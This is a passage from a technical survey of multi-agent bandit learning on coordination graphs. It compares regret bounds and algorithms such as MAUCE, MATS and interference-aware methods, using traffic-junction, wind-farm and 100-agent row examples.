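The regret has three parts. Exploratory rounds cost at most 1 each. Every other round costs at most about $2n\varepsilon$ because of prediction errors. Finally, there is a chance $\delta$ that the estimator fails, which could cost the full payoff in all $T$ rounds. For an action graph of induced width $w$, the total is at most of order

$$\frac{D(w+1)}{\varepsilon^2}\log(\cdot) + 2n\varepsilon T + \delta T.$$

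Lowering $\varepsilon$ increases the first part and reduces the second. Setting $\varepsilon = \delta = T^{-1/3}$ makes both grow as $T^{2/3}$, so the regret is at most of order $D(w+1)\,n\,T^{2/3}$ times a logarithmic factor. With 1,000 times as many rounds, this bound grows about 100-fold, so the bound on average regret per round falls to about a tenth.

The factor in front of the bound is also large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for the row of 100 agents falls below $T$, the largest possible loss, only after about $10^{16}$ rounds. Much of this delay comes from choosing $\varepsilon$ without regard to $D$, $w$ and $n$. Matching $\varepsilon$ to them changes the factor to $(D(w+1))^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, and the bound then falls below $T$ after about 24 million rounds. The paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how fast the method learns in practice.

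If no agent has more than $m$ actions, each round takes at most on the order of $n\,m^{2(w+1)}$ steps, counting each request to the estimator as one step. This falls to $n\,m^2$ if the action graph is a tree. Here $w$ is the width of the action part of the graph alone. Links among context variables, or between contexts and actions, don't slow the search, because only tables over actions remain once the learner has observed the context. In the flight example, the search for the best advertisement has width 2 however complicated the queries are.

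Those links do slow learning. If a local payoff depends on 20 yes-or-no sensors and two agents with two actions each, it has about four million unknown entries, and both the rank and the regret bound can grow accordingly. The bound improves when contexts come from a fixed distribution that puts most of the probability on a few of them. The learner can then ignore the rare contexts, count the full payoff as lost whenever one occurs, and use the smaller rank of the rest.

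Amin and colleagues named two limits of their method. First, the designer must specify the graph in advance, which they expected to be hard to learn because most versions of the same task for probabilistic models are NP-hard. Second, their regret bound grows faster than $\sqrt T$, the order achieved by many bandit algorithms, including one for contextual problems that takes exponential time. It was an open problem whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve $\sqrt T$ regret in their setting.

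### What happened to the √T question

For discussion of that problem, the 2011 paper refers to one that Abernethy and Rakhlin posed in 2009, in which a learner sorts examples into classes and finds out only whether each guess was right. According to *Efficient Methods for Online Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2021), Hazan and Kale solved it in 2011 with an efficient algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if the predictors are not too large. Their result does not cover a team's joint actions.

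An answer for coordination graphs follows from Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs*, extended to payoffs of the form $f\cdot z(x,a)$. In each round the learner

1. computes an estimate $\hat f$ of the unknown entries from past plays by regression,
2. draws a random list $\tilde f$ from a normal distribution centred on $\hat f$, which spreads widely in directions the plays have seldom tested,
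3. plays the joint action that maximizes $\tilde f\cdot z(x,a)$.

Entries about which the learner knows little sometimes come out high by chance, and it then tries them. The regret is of order $N^{3/2}\sqrt T$, apart from logarithms, even if an adversary picks each context after seeing all earlier plays. The running time is polynomial whenever step 3 is. For a team, $\tilde f$ is a complete set of local tables with the same scopes as the real ones, so variable elimination carries out step 3 exactly. Agrawal and Goyal do not discuss coordination graphs, but their theorem and elimination together give a polynomial-time method with $\sqrt T$ regret for any graph of small width. (Rescaling the payoffs to fit the theorem adds a further polynomial factor.)

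The other main approach adds a bonus for uncertainty to each joint action's estimated payoff. Its regret is only of order $N\sqrt T$. However, the bonus is proportional to $\sqrt{z^{\top}B^{-1}z}$, where the matrix $B$ summarizes past plays, and this can link the actions of agents who share no payoff. Maximizing such expressions is NP-hard in general.

The 2011 bound is still useful, even though the $\sqrt T$ bound has a better rate. For the row of 100 agents, the factor $N^{3/2}$ in the $\sqrt T$ bound is about 63,000, compared with about 290 for the factor in the well-tuned $T^{2/3}$ bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the $\sqrt T$ bound is smaller only beyond about $10^{14}$ rounds. Both are worst-case guarantees, so they don't show which method would learn faster on a real team.

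Hill, Nassif and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization*, used Thompson sampling at Amazon to choose the layout of a web page, with the image, the wording and other parts as the agents. The model has a payoff for each pair of parts and for each part paired with a feature of the context, and the only feedback is whether the visitor responds. Because every pair interacts, the graph is complete and finding the best layout is NP-hard. They therefore searched by changing one part at a time, and repeated the search from random starting layouts to reduce the risk of getting stuck, as the junctions do at MMM in quiet hours. Within a week of a live test with 48 layouts, purchases were 21% higher than with the median layout. The median is a modest standard, and a computer could have checked all 48 layouts.

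Researchers have since tried to remove the extra factor of $\sqrt N$ that separates Thompson sampling from the bonus method. Kitamura, Liu and Szepesvári (2026), in *Randomized Exploration for Linear Bandits via Absolute Perturbations*, run the maximization twice, once with the random noise added and once with it subtracted, and keep the better result. This makes the proof much simpler but does not improve the rate. A version that takes the largest of many perturbations approaches the bonus method as the number of perturbations grows, but the paper has no guarantee for a finite number. Jin (2026), in *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets*, found the best possible rate, up to logarithms, for general linear problems with adversarial contexts. For a problem the size of the 100-agent row, this rate is lower than $D\sqrt T$ by a factor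 of about 1.7. But Jin's algorithms search an enormous list of possible corrections to the estimate and do not run in polynomial time.

*Contextual Bandits with Large Action Spaces* (Zhu, Foster and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the assumption that the learner has a table entry for every context. It lets any regression method learn how the entries depend on the context, and it allows contexts in any order. In each round, the algorithm finds a small set of actions, one for each dimension, and can write every other action as a weighted sum of them. These actions correspond to the ten plays at the junctions. The weights are kept from getting too large, which limits the noise in the predictions. The regret is of order $\sqrt T$ if the regression method predicts well, and the running time does not depend on the number of actions. A simpler variant, which explores at a constant rate, again has regret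 of order $T^{2/3}$.

The payoffs may also drift, as when roadworks change the traffic from month to month. Regret is then usually measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight. In *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2025) study the case where payoffs change arbitrarily and contexts are drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They replace each policy by its average list $z$ over the contexts, which reduces the task to a bandit problem without contexts. If rush hour and quiet hours are equally likely, the best policy for the junctions has an average list with four entries of one half, and its average payoff is (5 + 3 + 3 + 4)/2 = 7.5. Their algorithm has regret of order $d^2\sqrt T$ for lists of length $d$, up to logarithmic factors. It runs in polynomial time if the learner can quickly maximize a linear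 payoff, as elimination does on thin graphs. They knew of no earlier polynomial-time method with regret growing more slowly than $T$ for problems that combine exponentially many joint actions, drifting payoffs and random contexts.

When the context never changes, a simpler method is enough. In *Follow the Perturbed Leader for Linear Bandits*, Wei (2026) adds random noise to the estimated entries and plays the joint action that is best under the noisy estimates, much as Thompson sampling does. Earlier versions had $T^{2/3}$ regret on general action sets. Wei achieved $d^{5/4}\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, by adapting the noise in each round to the past estimates.

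*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) drops the linear form and competes with the best policy in any finite list, again with random contexts and changing payoffs. It reaches $\sqrt T$ regret with polynomially many calls to an optimizer. However, without the linear form, one joint action's payoff gives no information about another's, and the bound contains the square root of the number of joint actions, which is 32 for ten agents with two actions each and about $10^{15}$ for 100 such agents.

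## Learning from local rewards (2009 to 2024)

A learner that sees only the team's total reward must infer the local payoffs by comparing joint actions. Often, though, it can measure each local payoff separately. For example, a wind farm meters each turbine, and a road authority can count cars on each stretch of road. With *local-reward feedback*, the learner observes one noisy reward for every local payoff in every round. It then has to estimate the average reward of each *local joint action*, which is one combination of actions by the agents in a single scope.

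In rush hour the three junctions have eight of these averages, four in each table, and each round measures two of them. Four rounds cover them all, for example MMM, MSM, SMS and SSS. A learner that sees only totals needs six rounds and still can't separate the two tables. The gain is larger for larger teams. In the row of 100 agents with four actions each, the odd-numbered agents can all take one action while the even-numbered agents all take the same or a different one. Trying all 16 combinations takes 16 rounds and covers all 1,584 local joint actions. With totals alone, the team needs 1,192 rounds, and each total contains the noise of all 99 local rewards.

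Early work on this problem came from distributed constraint optimization. In 2009, Jain and colleagues studied mobile robots that form a radio network. A robot learns the strength of a link only by moving and measuring it, and time is limited, so the robots try to maximize the total signal over the whole period. In 2012, Stranders and colleagues treated every local payoff as a bandit problem. Their algorithm, HEIST, passes messages between agents to look for the joint action with the highest optimistic estimate. Its regret guarantees cover only graphs without loops, according to *Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling for Bandit Applications with Sparse Neighbourhood Structures* (Verstraeten, Bargiacchi and colleagues, 2019).

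### An optimistic score for each joint action

Multi-Agent Upper-Confidence Exploration, or MAUCE, also works on graphs with loops. Bargiacchi, Verstraeten and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Coordinate with Coordination Graphs in Repeated Single-Stage Multi-Agent Decision Problems*, introduced it, and Bargiacchi (2024), in *Controlling large scale multi-agent environments with model-based reinforcement learning*, sets it out at length. In round $t$ the team plays the joint action with the highest score

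$$\sum_e \hat u_e(a_e) + \sqrt{\tfrac12 \ln(t|A|)\sum_e \frac{r_e^2}{n_e(a_e)}}.$$

Here $\hat u_e(a_e)$ is the average reward so far from the local joint action $a_e$, $n_e(a_e)$ is the number of times the team has played it, and $|A|$ is the number of joint actions. Local rewards lie between 0 and $r_e$. The first sum estimates the payoff, and the square root is a bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus depends on how often the team has played each part of a joint action. An untried joint action gets only a small bonus if the team has played all its parts often, so the team can skip most of the $4^{100}$ joint actions in the long row.

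The uncertainties go under one square root because errors in independent averages partly cancel. An older method, Learning with Linear Rewards, gives each local payoff its own bonus and adds the bonuses. With 99 equally uncertain local payoffs, this makes the total bonus $\sqrt{99}$ (about ten) times as large, so the team spends more rounds on poor joint actions.

### Why elimination has to carry pairs

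Ordinary variable elimination can't maximize the score, because the square root of a sum is not a sum of local terms. In the junction example, suppose it is round 100 of rush hour, local rewards range from 0 to 8, and every average so far equals the true payoff. Junction 2 has shown S in 16 rounds. In those rounds, junction 1 showed M twice and S 14 times, while junction 3 showed M four times and S 12 times. The factor multiplying the square root is $\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln 800} = 1.83$.

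| Joint action | Estimated payoff | Sum of $64/n$ | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSM | 1 + 2 = 3 | 32 + 16 = 48 | 12.67 | 15.67 |
| MSS | 1 + 4 = 5 | 32 + 5.33 = 37.33 | 11.17 | **16.17** |
| SSM | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4.57 + 16 = 20.57 | 8.29 | **12.29** |
| SSS | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4.57 + 5.33 = 9.90 | 5.75 | 11.75 |

With junction 2 on S, the reply at junction 3 with the better score is S if junction 1 shows M, and M if junction 1 shows S. Junction 1 affects this choice even though it shares no payoff table with junction 3, because the score includes a square root, which rises more slowly as the quantity under it grows. When the team knows little about junctions 1 and 2, further uncertainty about junctions 2 and 3 adds less to the bonus, so the better reply at junction 3 is the one with the higher estimated payoff.

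Junction 3 therefore can't settle on one reply when it is eliminated. MAUCE modifies elimination so that every table entry is a set of pairs, each with an estimated payoff and an uncertainty $r_e^2/n_e$. If junction 2 chooses S, junction 3 passes on both (2, 16) and (4, 5.33). MAUCE adds pairs from different tables component by component, so each resulting pair holds the total payoff and uncertainty so far.

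Without pruning, the sets would grow exponentially as agents leave the graph. The procedure can discard a pair if another pair is at least as large in both components. It also works out the smallest and largest uncertainty, $L$ and $U$, that the rest of the graph could still add. Writing $\kappa$ for the factor 1.83, it drops the pair $(m_1, v_1)$ if some other pair $(m_2, v_2)$ satisfies

$$m_1 + \kappa\sqrt{v_1 + U} < m_2 + \kappa\sqrt{v_2 + L}.$$

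The gap between $L$ and $U$ narrows as elimination proceeds. Once the last agent is eliminated, both are zero, and only the best joint action remains. The result is exact, but Bargiacchi's documentation for AIToolbox, a free software library, describes the procedure as "somewhat complex and slow" and suggests Thompson sampling as a faster alternative.

### Logarithmic regret and its conditions

The regret bound assumes that the local rewards are independent draws from fixed distributions and that the ranges $r_e$ add up to 1, which puts the team's payoff between 0 and 1. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best joint action and the next best, and $\tilde A$ the number of local joint actions in all the tables together. Then the expected regret after $T$ rounds is at most

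$$\frac{2\tilde A\,\ln(T|A|)\sum_e r_e^2}{\Delta^2} + \ln T + 1.$$

The proof separates the rounds into two kinds. Sometimes the team plays a joint action whose shortfall is more than twice its bonus. That requires badly wrong estimates, which have probability at most $1/t$ in round $t$, and these probabilities add up to at most $\ln T + 1$. In any other round with a loss, the bonus is at least half the shortfall, so the team must have played some part of the joint action only a few times. The round adds one to that part's count, so this can happen only a limited number of times for each of the $\tilde A$ local joint actions. (The proof treats the counts as fixed in advance, although they depend on earlier rewards. A stricter analysis might need a larger bonus.)

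If all local payoffs have the same range, the first term is at most $2K^d(\ln T + n\ln K)/\Delta^2$ for $n$ agents with at most $K$ actions each and scopes of at most $d$ agents. This is why the regret is described as logarithmic in the number of rounds $T$ and linear in the number of agents.

The linear growth holds only if $\Delta$ stays the same as the team grows, but $\Delta$ usually shrinks. Since the best possible total is always 1, one agent's mistake reduces the total by a smaller fraction in a larger team. In the row of 100 agents, suppose the second-best joint action falls short of the best by half the range of one local payoff. Then $\Delta$ is about 0.005, and the bound falls below $T$ only after about 200 million rounds. For rows of this kind, the bound grows roughly with the cube of the number of agents.

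### Sampling the local tables

Verstraeten and colleagues avoid the square root by using Thompson sampling. In each round of their method, MATS, the learner

1. draws a plausible average for every local joint action from its *posterior*, the probability distribution that combines earlier beliefs with the rewards so far,
2. runs ordinary variable elimination on the tables it has drawn,
3. plays the resulting joint action and observes the local rewards,
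4. updates the posterior of each local joint action it played.

If local rewards are either 0 or 1, the learner can start with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution for each table entry, then add 1 to the first parameter after each success and to the second after each failure. After three successes in four plays, draws from this distribution have a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.19. After 30 successes in 40 plays, the mean is 0.74 and the standard deviation is 0.07. Each entry has its own posterior, whereas Thompson sampling from total rewards needs a regression over all the entries at once.

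The guarantee concerns *Bayesian regret*, which is the average regret over problems drawn from the learner's own prior. Suppose the team's average payoff always lies between 0 and 1, there are $\rho$ local payoffs, and $\sigma$ limits the noise in each local reward. Then the Bayesian regret is at most

$$\sqrt{64\,\sigma^2\tilde A\,\rho\,T\ln(\tilde A T)} + \frac{2}{\tilde A}.$$

The bound does not depend on the gap $\Delta$. In the row of 100 agents with equal ranges, each local reward lies between 0 and 1/99, so $\sigma$ is at most 1/198. The bound is then about $16\sqrt{T\ln(1584\,T)}$, which falls below $T$ after some 4,000 rounds, far sooner than MAUCE's bound does. But it holds only on average over the prior, so a particular team could do much worse. The proof needs exact elimination, and Verstraeten and colleagues note that replacing it with max-plus would invalidate the bound.

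### Eleven turbines in the wind

A turbine produces the most power when it faces the wind directly, but it then leaves slower, turbulent air for the turbines behind it. Turning it slightly reduces its own power but steers this wake away from the others. Both groups of researchers tested their methods on a simulated farm of 11 turbines with one wind direction and a wind speed that varied around 8.1 metres per second.

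The four turbines at the back always face the wind, since nothing stands behind them. The other seven each choose among three angles, so there are $3^7 = 2{,}187$ joint actions. Each local payoff has a scope of at most three turbines, whose wakes can reach the same places. The simulator outputs each turbine's power, and the designers had to assign these figures to scopes. They gave each of the three front turbines a separate local payoff, because its power depends only on its own angle. This reduces the noise in the other local rewards.

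Bargiacchi compared MAUCE with Learning with Linear Rewards and with Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, the 2004 method of Kok and Vlassis. On the wind farm, Learning with Linear Rewards did no better than random choice. MAUCE led Sparse Cooperative Q-learning by about 43 after 10,000 rounds and 81 after 40,000, where a round can earn at most 1. The lead after 40,000 rounds averages only about 0.002 per round. Bargiacchi thinks finer tuning would probably have improved Sparse Cooperative Q-learning, but would have taken considerable time.

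Verstraeten and colleagues report that the turbines' normalized power production was five times as high with MATS as with MAUCE. The normalization rescales power between a minimum and a maximum, so this does not mean five times as much electricity. The simulator is slow, and the curves average only ten runs.

They also compared MATS and MAUCE on three invented problems. In the first, 11 agents in a row earn yes-or-no rewards and do best when their actions alternate between 0 and 1 along the row. MATS solved it within a few rounds, while MAUCE was still choosing many poor joint actions after 10,000. In the second, villages send vans of workers to nearby mines, and each mine yields a gem with a probability that rises with the number of workers. After about 40,000 rounds, MAUCE's regret was three times that of MATS. The third is a row of agents with rewards from a Poisson distribution, which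 has no upper limit and so breaks the assumptions of both proofs. MATS's regret levelled off after about 7,500 rounds, while MAUCE's kept rising.

Part of this advantage comes from MATS starting with the correct type of reward distribution in the invented problems, though not its averages, whereas MAUCE uses only the range. For the Poisson rewards, Verstraeten and colleagues had to choose an artificial range of 1, which covers 95% of the rewards from the best joint action. On the wind farm, MATS was not given the correct distribution type. It assumed normally distributed power with unknown mean and variance, and still did better than MAUCE with a range set by hand.

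### The worst case for Thompson sampling

A regret bound averaged over a prior does not guarantee anything about one particular wind farm. In *Finite-Time Frequentist Regret Bounds of Multi-Agent Thompson Sampling on Sparse Hypergraphs*, Jin, Hsu and colleagues (2023) looked for a bound that holds for every set of mean local rewards.

A learner with a single agent keeps neglecting the best action only while one draw is too low. The corresponding proof for a team is harder because it requires the draws for all $\rho$ local payoffs of the best joint action to be high enough in the same round, and the probability of that shrinks exponentially with $\rho$. Other joint actions also share parts with the best one, which complicates the proof further because the team may have played some parts of the best action often and others rarely, depending on past luck.

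Extending the single-agent proof directly gives regret of order $T^{(2\rho-1)/(2\rho)}$. With ten local payoffs that is $T^{0.95}$, hardly better than not learning at all. Jin and colleagues improved the rate to $\sqrt T$ by multiplying the variance of the draws by $\ln T$, which keeps the probability of a sufficiently high draw above a constant. They also changed the algorithm. In their variant, the learner draws a random value for each local joint action with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise uses the plain average. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ gives ordinary MATS with the wider draws. Apart from logarithms and constants, the regret is at most of order

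$$\rho\sqrt{\big((C/\varepsilon)^{\rho} + \tilde A\big)\,T},$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the problem.

They also proved that no method can guarantee regret below the order of $\sqrt{\tilde A T/\rho}$ on every problem. If the number of local payoffs is small and fixed, the two bounds therefore grow at the same rate in $T$ and $\tilde A$, up to logarithms. "Sparse" in the paper's title must mean few local payoffs in total. A row of 100 agents has as few edges as a connected graph of that size can have, but it still has 99 local payoffs, and even with $C = 2$ the factor $2^{99}$ is about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

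Jin and colleagues constructed a problem on which ordinary MATS, without the wider draws, has regret that grows exponentially with $\rho$, so the exponential factor is not just a weakness of the proof. Their upper bound is for the version with wider draws, so the two results concern slightly different algorithms. Such problems may be rare, and the earlier experiments show no sign of them.

Exploring less often weakens the upper bound on regret, but in experiments on rows of ten agents, with scopes of two or three, regret fell as $\varepsilon$ went from 1 down to 0.1 and rose quickly below that. At 0.1 the variant had lower regret than MATS and MAUCE, with both yes-or-no and Poisson rewards. It also ran faster, because it drew fewer random numbers. Jin and colleagues left open why the experiments differ from the theory.

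### Finding one good joint action

Sometimes losses during learning don't matter. For example, an engineer with a simulator may only want a good joint action at the end. Finding one is called *best-arm identification*, since "arm" is the usual word for an action in bandit research.

Bargiacchi and others adapted R-MAX for this purpose. The learner starts by assuming that every local joint action earns its maximum $r_e$. It repeatedly plays the joint action that elimination finds best, and it replaces a local joint action's assumed value with its average reward after $m$ measurements. It stops when every part of the best joint action has $m$ measurements, and recommends that joint action. A second version, based on V-MAX, assumes the maximum only for the missing measurements, so it drops poor options earlier.

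The table gives results for the row with yes-or-no rewards, with a tolerance of 5% of the highest possible team payoff and a permitted failure rate of 5%. The guarantee is the number of rounds within which the method should finish, according to the theory.

| Agents | $m$ | Guarantee, rounds | R-MAX version, average | V-MAX version, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82 | 2,952 | 328 | 98 |
| 20 | 39 | 2,964 | 156 | 55 |
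| 50 | 16 | 3,136 | 65 | 32 |

In all these tests the recommended joint action was within the tolerance. Larger teams finish sooner because the tolerance grows with team size. For 50 agents, 5% of the maximum is 2.45 local rewards, so a joint action in which several agents choose badly can still be within the tolerance. In most runs across the test problems, the recommendation was not the best joint action. The proof bounds the estimation error as if the learner had picked its recommendation in advance, but the learner picks a joint action because its estimated reward is high. The claim that the number of rounds hardly depends on team size is therefore supported more by these experiments than by the theorem.

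*Best Arm Identification in Graphical Bilinear Bandits* (Rizk, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) also reduces the number of measurements needed, by assuming that all edges follow the same rule. Each action is a list of numbers $x$, such as the settings of an antenna, and an edge between agents $i$ and $j$ has average reward $x_i^\top M x_j$. The unknown matrix $M$ is the same for every edge, so one round on a graph with 200 edges gives 200 measurements of it. If each agent draws its own action at random from a suitable distribution, the resulting pairs measure $M$ efficiently, and no two edges need different actions from the same agent. How fast the estimate improves depends on the graph. In a ring, it improves at the same rate as in a standard problem with freely chosen pairs. In a star, every edge in a round involves the same action by the hub, so the measurements are less varied.

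### Fewer rounds or less computation

Rizk and colleagues prove that finding the best joint action is NP-hard even when $M$ is known exactly, because the maximum-cut problem is a special case. Their algorithm checks all $K^2$ pairs of actions to find the one with the highest reward on a single edge, then tries to place that pair on many edges. It goes through the agents one by one and gives each agent whichever of the two actions fewer of its neighbours have so far. At least half of the edges end up with the best pair, so the total payoff is at least halfway from the lowest possible total to the highest. A better general guarantee would improve on the best known result of this kind for maximum cut, a problem open since 2001.

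The same obstacle affects MATS. Jin and colleagues state that elimination takes time proportional to the number of local joint actions, which is four per edge when each agent has two actions. This holds for rows and other trees. It can't hold for all graphs unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, because maximum cut is NP-hard and also has only four local joint actions per edge.

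Deciding which joint actions to test is a further computational problem. Vannella, Proutiere and Jeong's *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) derives the smallest average number of rounds that any method needs to find the best joint action with a given confidence. This number depends on the payoffs, and computing it means finding what share of rounds to give each joint action so that the data can best rule out every rival to the optimal one. This is easy to compute for the eight joint actions of the junctions, but the row of 100 agents has $4^{100}$ shares to choose.

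They therefore use a *mean-field* approximation, in which each agent picks its action independently using its own probabilities. For the 100 agents this leaves 400 probabilities. The resulting testing plan may need more rounds than the best one, because it can't make agents explore particular combinations together. The program that gives the lowest possible regret has the same exponential size. Applied to that program, the mean-field approximation gives a regret target on the scale of $\rho K^d$, the number of local joint actions, which is 1,584 for the row.

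### One context at a time

None of these methods uses a context. The wind farm's coordination graph is valid only for one wind direction and speed, and Verstraeten and colleagues suggest dividing wind conditions into categories with a graph for each. If the team also learned separately in each category, it would ignore what the categories have in common. At the junctions, separate learners for rush hour and quiet hours would each have to estimate $u_{23}$, although it is the same in both periods.

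## Contexts and interference in bandits (2020 to 2026)

The team can keep two versions of $u_{12}$, one for rush hour and one for quiet hours, and a single version of $u_{23}$, as in the model of Amin and colleagues, so the junctions don't need separate learners for the two contexts. This approach doesn't work when the context is a queue length or a temperature, which can take any value. The learner then has to apply what it learned in one context to similar ones.

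### Balls that shrink as data arrive

*Context-Aware Multi-Agent Coordination with Loose Couplings and Repeated Interaction* (Lin, He and An, 2020) proposes an algorithm for this problem called MACUCB. The learner sees a context $x_i$ for each agent $i$. Agent $i$ earns a noisy *score* whose average, $\mu_i(a_i, x_i)$, depends only on its own action and context. The agents belong to overlapping groups, and the payoff of group $e$ is a function $f_e$ of its members' actions and average scores. The team's payoff is the sum of the group payoffs. After each round the learner observes every agent's score.

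The method assumes that if two contexts are a distance $D$ apart, the average scores for the same action differ by at most $D$. For each action of each agent, the learner starts with one ball of radius 1 that covers all the contexts. A ball stores the average score from the rounds in which the learner used it. After $m$ such rounds, the average can be wrong for two reasons. Chance contributes an error of up to about

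$$\sqrt{\frac{4\ln T}{1+m}},$$

and the spread of contexts inside the ball contributes up to its radius. Once the first error is no larger than the second, more data in the same ball would help little. The learner then creates a ball of half the radius around the current context, and uses the smaller ball for contexts that fall inside it.

In each round the learner plays the joint action with the highest sum of estimated group payoffs and uncertainty bonuses. MAUCE, the context-free method of 2018, puts all the uncertainties under one square root, so it needs a modified form of variable elimination. MACUCB sums a separate bonus for each agent, so ordinary variable elimination finds the maximum.

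The regret bound follows from counting balls. If contexts have $d$ dimensions, covering them with balls of radius $r$ takes about $r^{-d}$ balls. The learner uses each ball about $r^{-2}$ times before it creates a smaller one, and each use costs about $r$, which gives a total of $r^{-(d+1)}$. In the remaining rounds the balls are smaller, so the loss is at most about $rT$. The two amounts are equal when $r = T^{-1/(d+2)}$, and the regret is then of order

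$$T^{(d+1)/(d+2)},$$

apart from logarithms. The exponent is 2/3 for one context variable, 3/4 for two and 11/12 for ten, so the guarantee is weak unless contexts have few dimensions.

### Renting computers near the users

Lin and colleagues tested MACUCB on a simulated game company that rents computing power in five small data centres near its players. Each centre is an agent that chooses how many virtual machines to rent. Its score is the processing time saved minus the rental cost, and its context is recent demand and the time of day. The centres serve three regions, which have three, two and two centres, and a region's payoff is the lowest score among its centres. Demand came from a record of 400,000 real computing tasks, and each run lasted 5,000 rounds.

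With four rental options per centre, MAUCE had lower regret than MACUCB although it ignored the context. Its lead shrank as the number of options grew, and MACUCB overtook it at seven. This may be because MAUCE has to learn a payoff for every combination of options in a region, which is 96 numbers with four options and 441 with seven. MACUCB starts with one ball per option and centre, which makes 20 and 35. It needs so few because it is given the rule that combines the scores, so the test does not separate the value of the context from the value of knowing that rule. The 5,000 rounds were also too few to divide the contexts finely, since a ball of radius 1 needs 34 uses before it gets a smaller one, a ball of radius ½ needs 136, and one of radius ¼ needs 545.

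Two variants did better than MAUCE at every size. In one, the centres share their balls, so each centre gets five observations per round instead of one. The other also uses the demand observed after each round to work out what every option would have earned. A standard bandit method that treats each joint action as a single choice did worse than random choice with six or more options. Six options give 7,776 joint actions, too many for it to try each one even once.

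In this model, the agents have little to learn about one another. Context and action affect the payoff through each agent's own score, and the algorithm can query the functions $f_e$ freely. In the junction example, a designer would have to specify that matching lights are worth more than mixed ones, and MACUCB would learn only how well each junction does under each light.

### Interference: the same structure in statistics

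Statisticians arrived at local payoffs through the design of experiments. The usual analysis assumes that each person's outcome depends only on that person's treatment. This assumption fails when a vaccinated person protects others, or when a discount on one product reduces sales of another. Statisticians call this *interference*. They call agents *units* and actions *treatments*, and a single experimenter usually assigns all the treatments.

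Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Network Interference*, consider $n$ units with $K$ possible treatments each. Unit $i$'s average reward $r_i$ depends on the treatments of at most $s$ units, usually including $i$ itself, and the experimenter observes every unit's reward. The payoff is therefore factored, with one local payoff per unit. The coordination graph joins two units if both affect the reward of some unit, so it can have more edges than the network of influences. In a row where each unit affects its immediate neighbours, for example, units 1 and 3 are joined because both affect unit 2.

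If each unit has a single reward, a hub's reward depends on the treatments of all its neighbours at once, which is the same drawback as in a graphical game.

For smaller neighbourhoods, Agarwal and colleagues turn the problem into linear regression with a *Fourier expansion*. Suppose there are two treatments, coded as $+1$ and $-1$. Any function of $n$ such numbers is a weighted sum of products,

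$$r_i(a) = \sum_{S} \theta_{i,S} \prod_{j \in S} a_j,$$

with one term for each subset $S$ of the units, or $2^n$ in all. The weight $\theta_{i,S}$ is the average of $r_i(a)\prod_{j\in S}a_j$ over all joint actions. Suppose $S$ contains a unit $k$ that has no influence on $i$. Joint actions then come in pairs that differ only in $a_k$. Both members of a pair have the same $r_i$, but their products have opposite signs, so they cancel and the weight is zero. At most $2^s$ terms remain. With $K$ treatments, several $\pm1$ digits encode each treatment, and at most $K^s$ terms remain if $K$ is a power of two. (Otherwise the experimenter can duplicate some treatments to reach one.)

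With M as $+1$ and S as $-1$, the rush-hour total at the three junctions is

$$4.5 + 0.75\,a_1 + 0.25\,a_3 + 1.25\,a_1a_2 + 1.25\,a_2a_3.$$

The terms in $a_1a_3$ and $a_1a_2a_3$ are missing because no local payoff contains both junctions 1 and 3. The weight of $a_2$ alone also happens to be zero. The formula gives 8 for MMM and 6 for SSS, as before.

If the experimenter knows the network, the first algorithm assigns treatments at random at first, estimates each unit's weights by least squares, and then plays the best joint action under those estimates for the remaining rounds. Its regret, measured as the average loss per unit, is of order $(K^sT)^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms and a small power of $s$. A second algorithm drops poor joint actions step by step and has regret of order $\sqrt{nK^sT}$. Estimating only the total reward instead of each unit's weights would raise the first bound by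 a factor of $n^{2/3}$.

### Matching limits from above and below

Jamshidi, Shahverdikondori and Kiyavash (2025), in *Graph-Dependent Regret Bounds in Multi-Armed Bandits with Interference*, removed the growth with $n$ from the $\sqrt T$ bound. Their algorithm groups the units that have exactly the same neighbourhood, such as the members of a family who all influence one another and nobody else. The $m$ units of a group $P$ share one bonus,

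$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)\,m}{n_P(a)}},$$

where $n_P(a)$ counts the rounds in which the group's neighbourhood received the treatments in $a$, and $\delta$ is a small permitted chance of error. Separate bonuses for the $m$ units would add up to $\sqrt m$ times as much. The group's bonus depends only on treatments in its neighbourhood, so it fits into a local table, and the algorithm still picks the joint action with the highest total. If there are $M$ groups, the average regret per unit is at most of order $\sqrt{MK^sT/n}$, up to logarithms.

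For a row of 100 units with four treatments each, $s$ is 3 and no two units have the same neighbourhood. The bounds after a million rounds, without constants and logarithms, are as follows.

| Method | Bound | Average loss per unit and round |
|---|---|---|
| Random trial, then commitment | $16\,T^{2/3}$ | 0.16 |
| Step-by-step elimination of joint actions | $80\sqrt T$ | 0.08 |
| Grouped bonuses | $8\sqrt T$ | 0.008 |

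Jamshidi and colleagues also proved lower bounds, which hold for every algorithm. One uses a set of units in which no two are neighbours or share a neighbour. The experimenter can set the treatments around each of these units independently, so each is a separate bandit problem with $K^s$ choices, and no algorithm can avoid the regret of learning it. In the row, every third unit can be used, which gives a lower bound of about $2.6\sqrt T$, a third of the upper bound. A second lower bound is close to the upper one when the network consists of a few dense clusters. On any network, the upper and lower bounds differ by at most a factor of $\sqrt n$, again ignoring logarithms.

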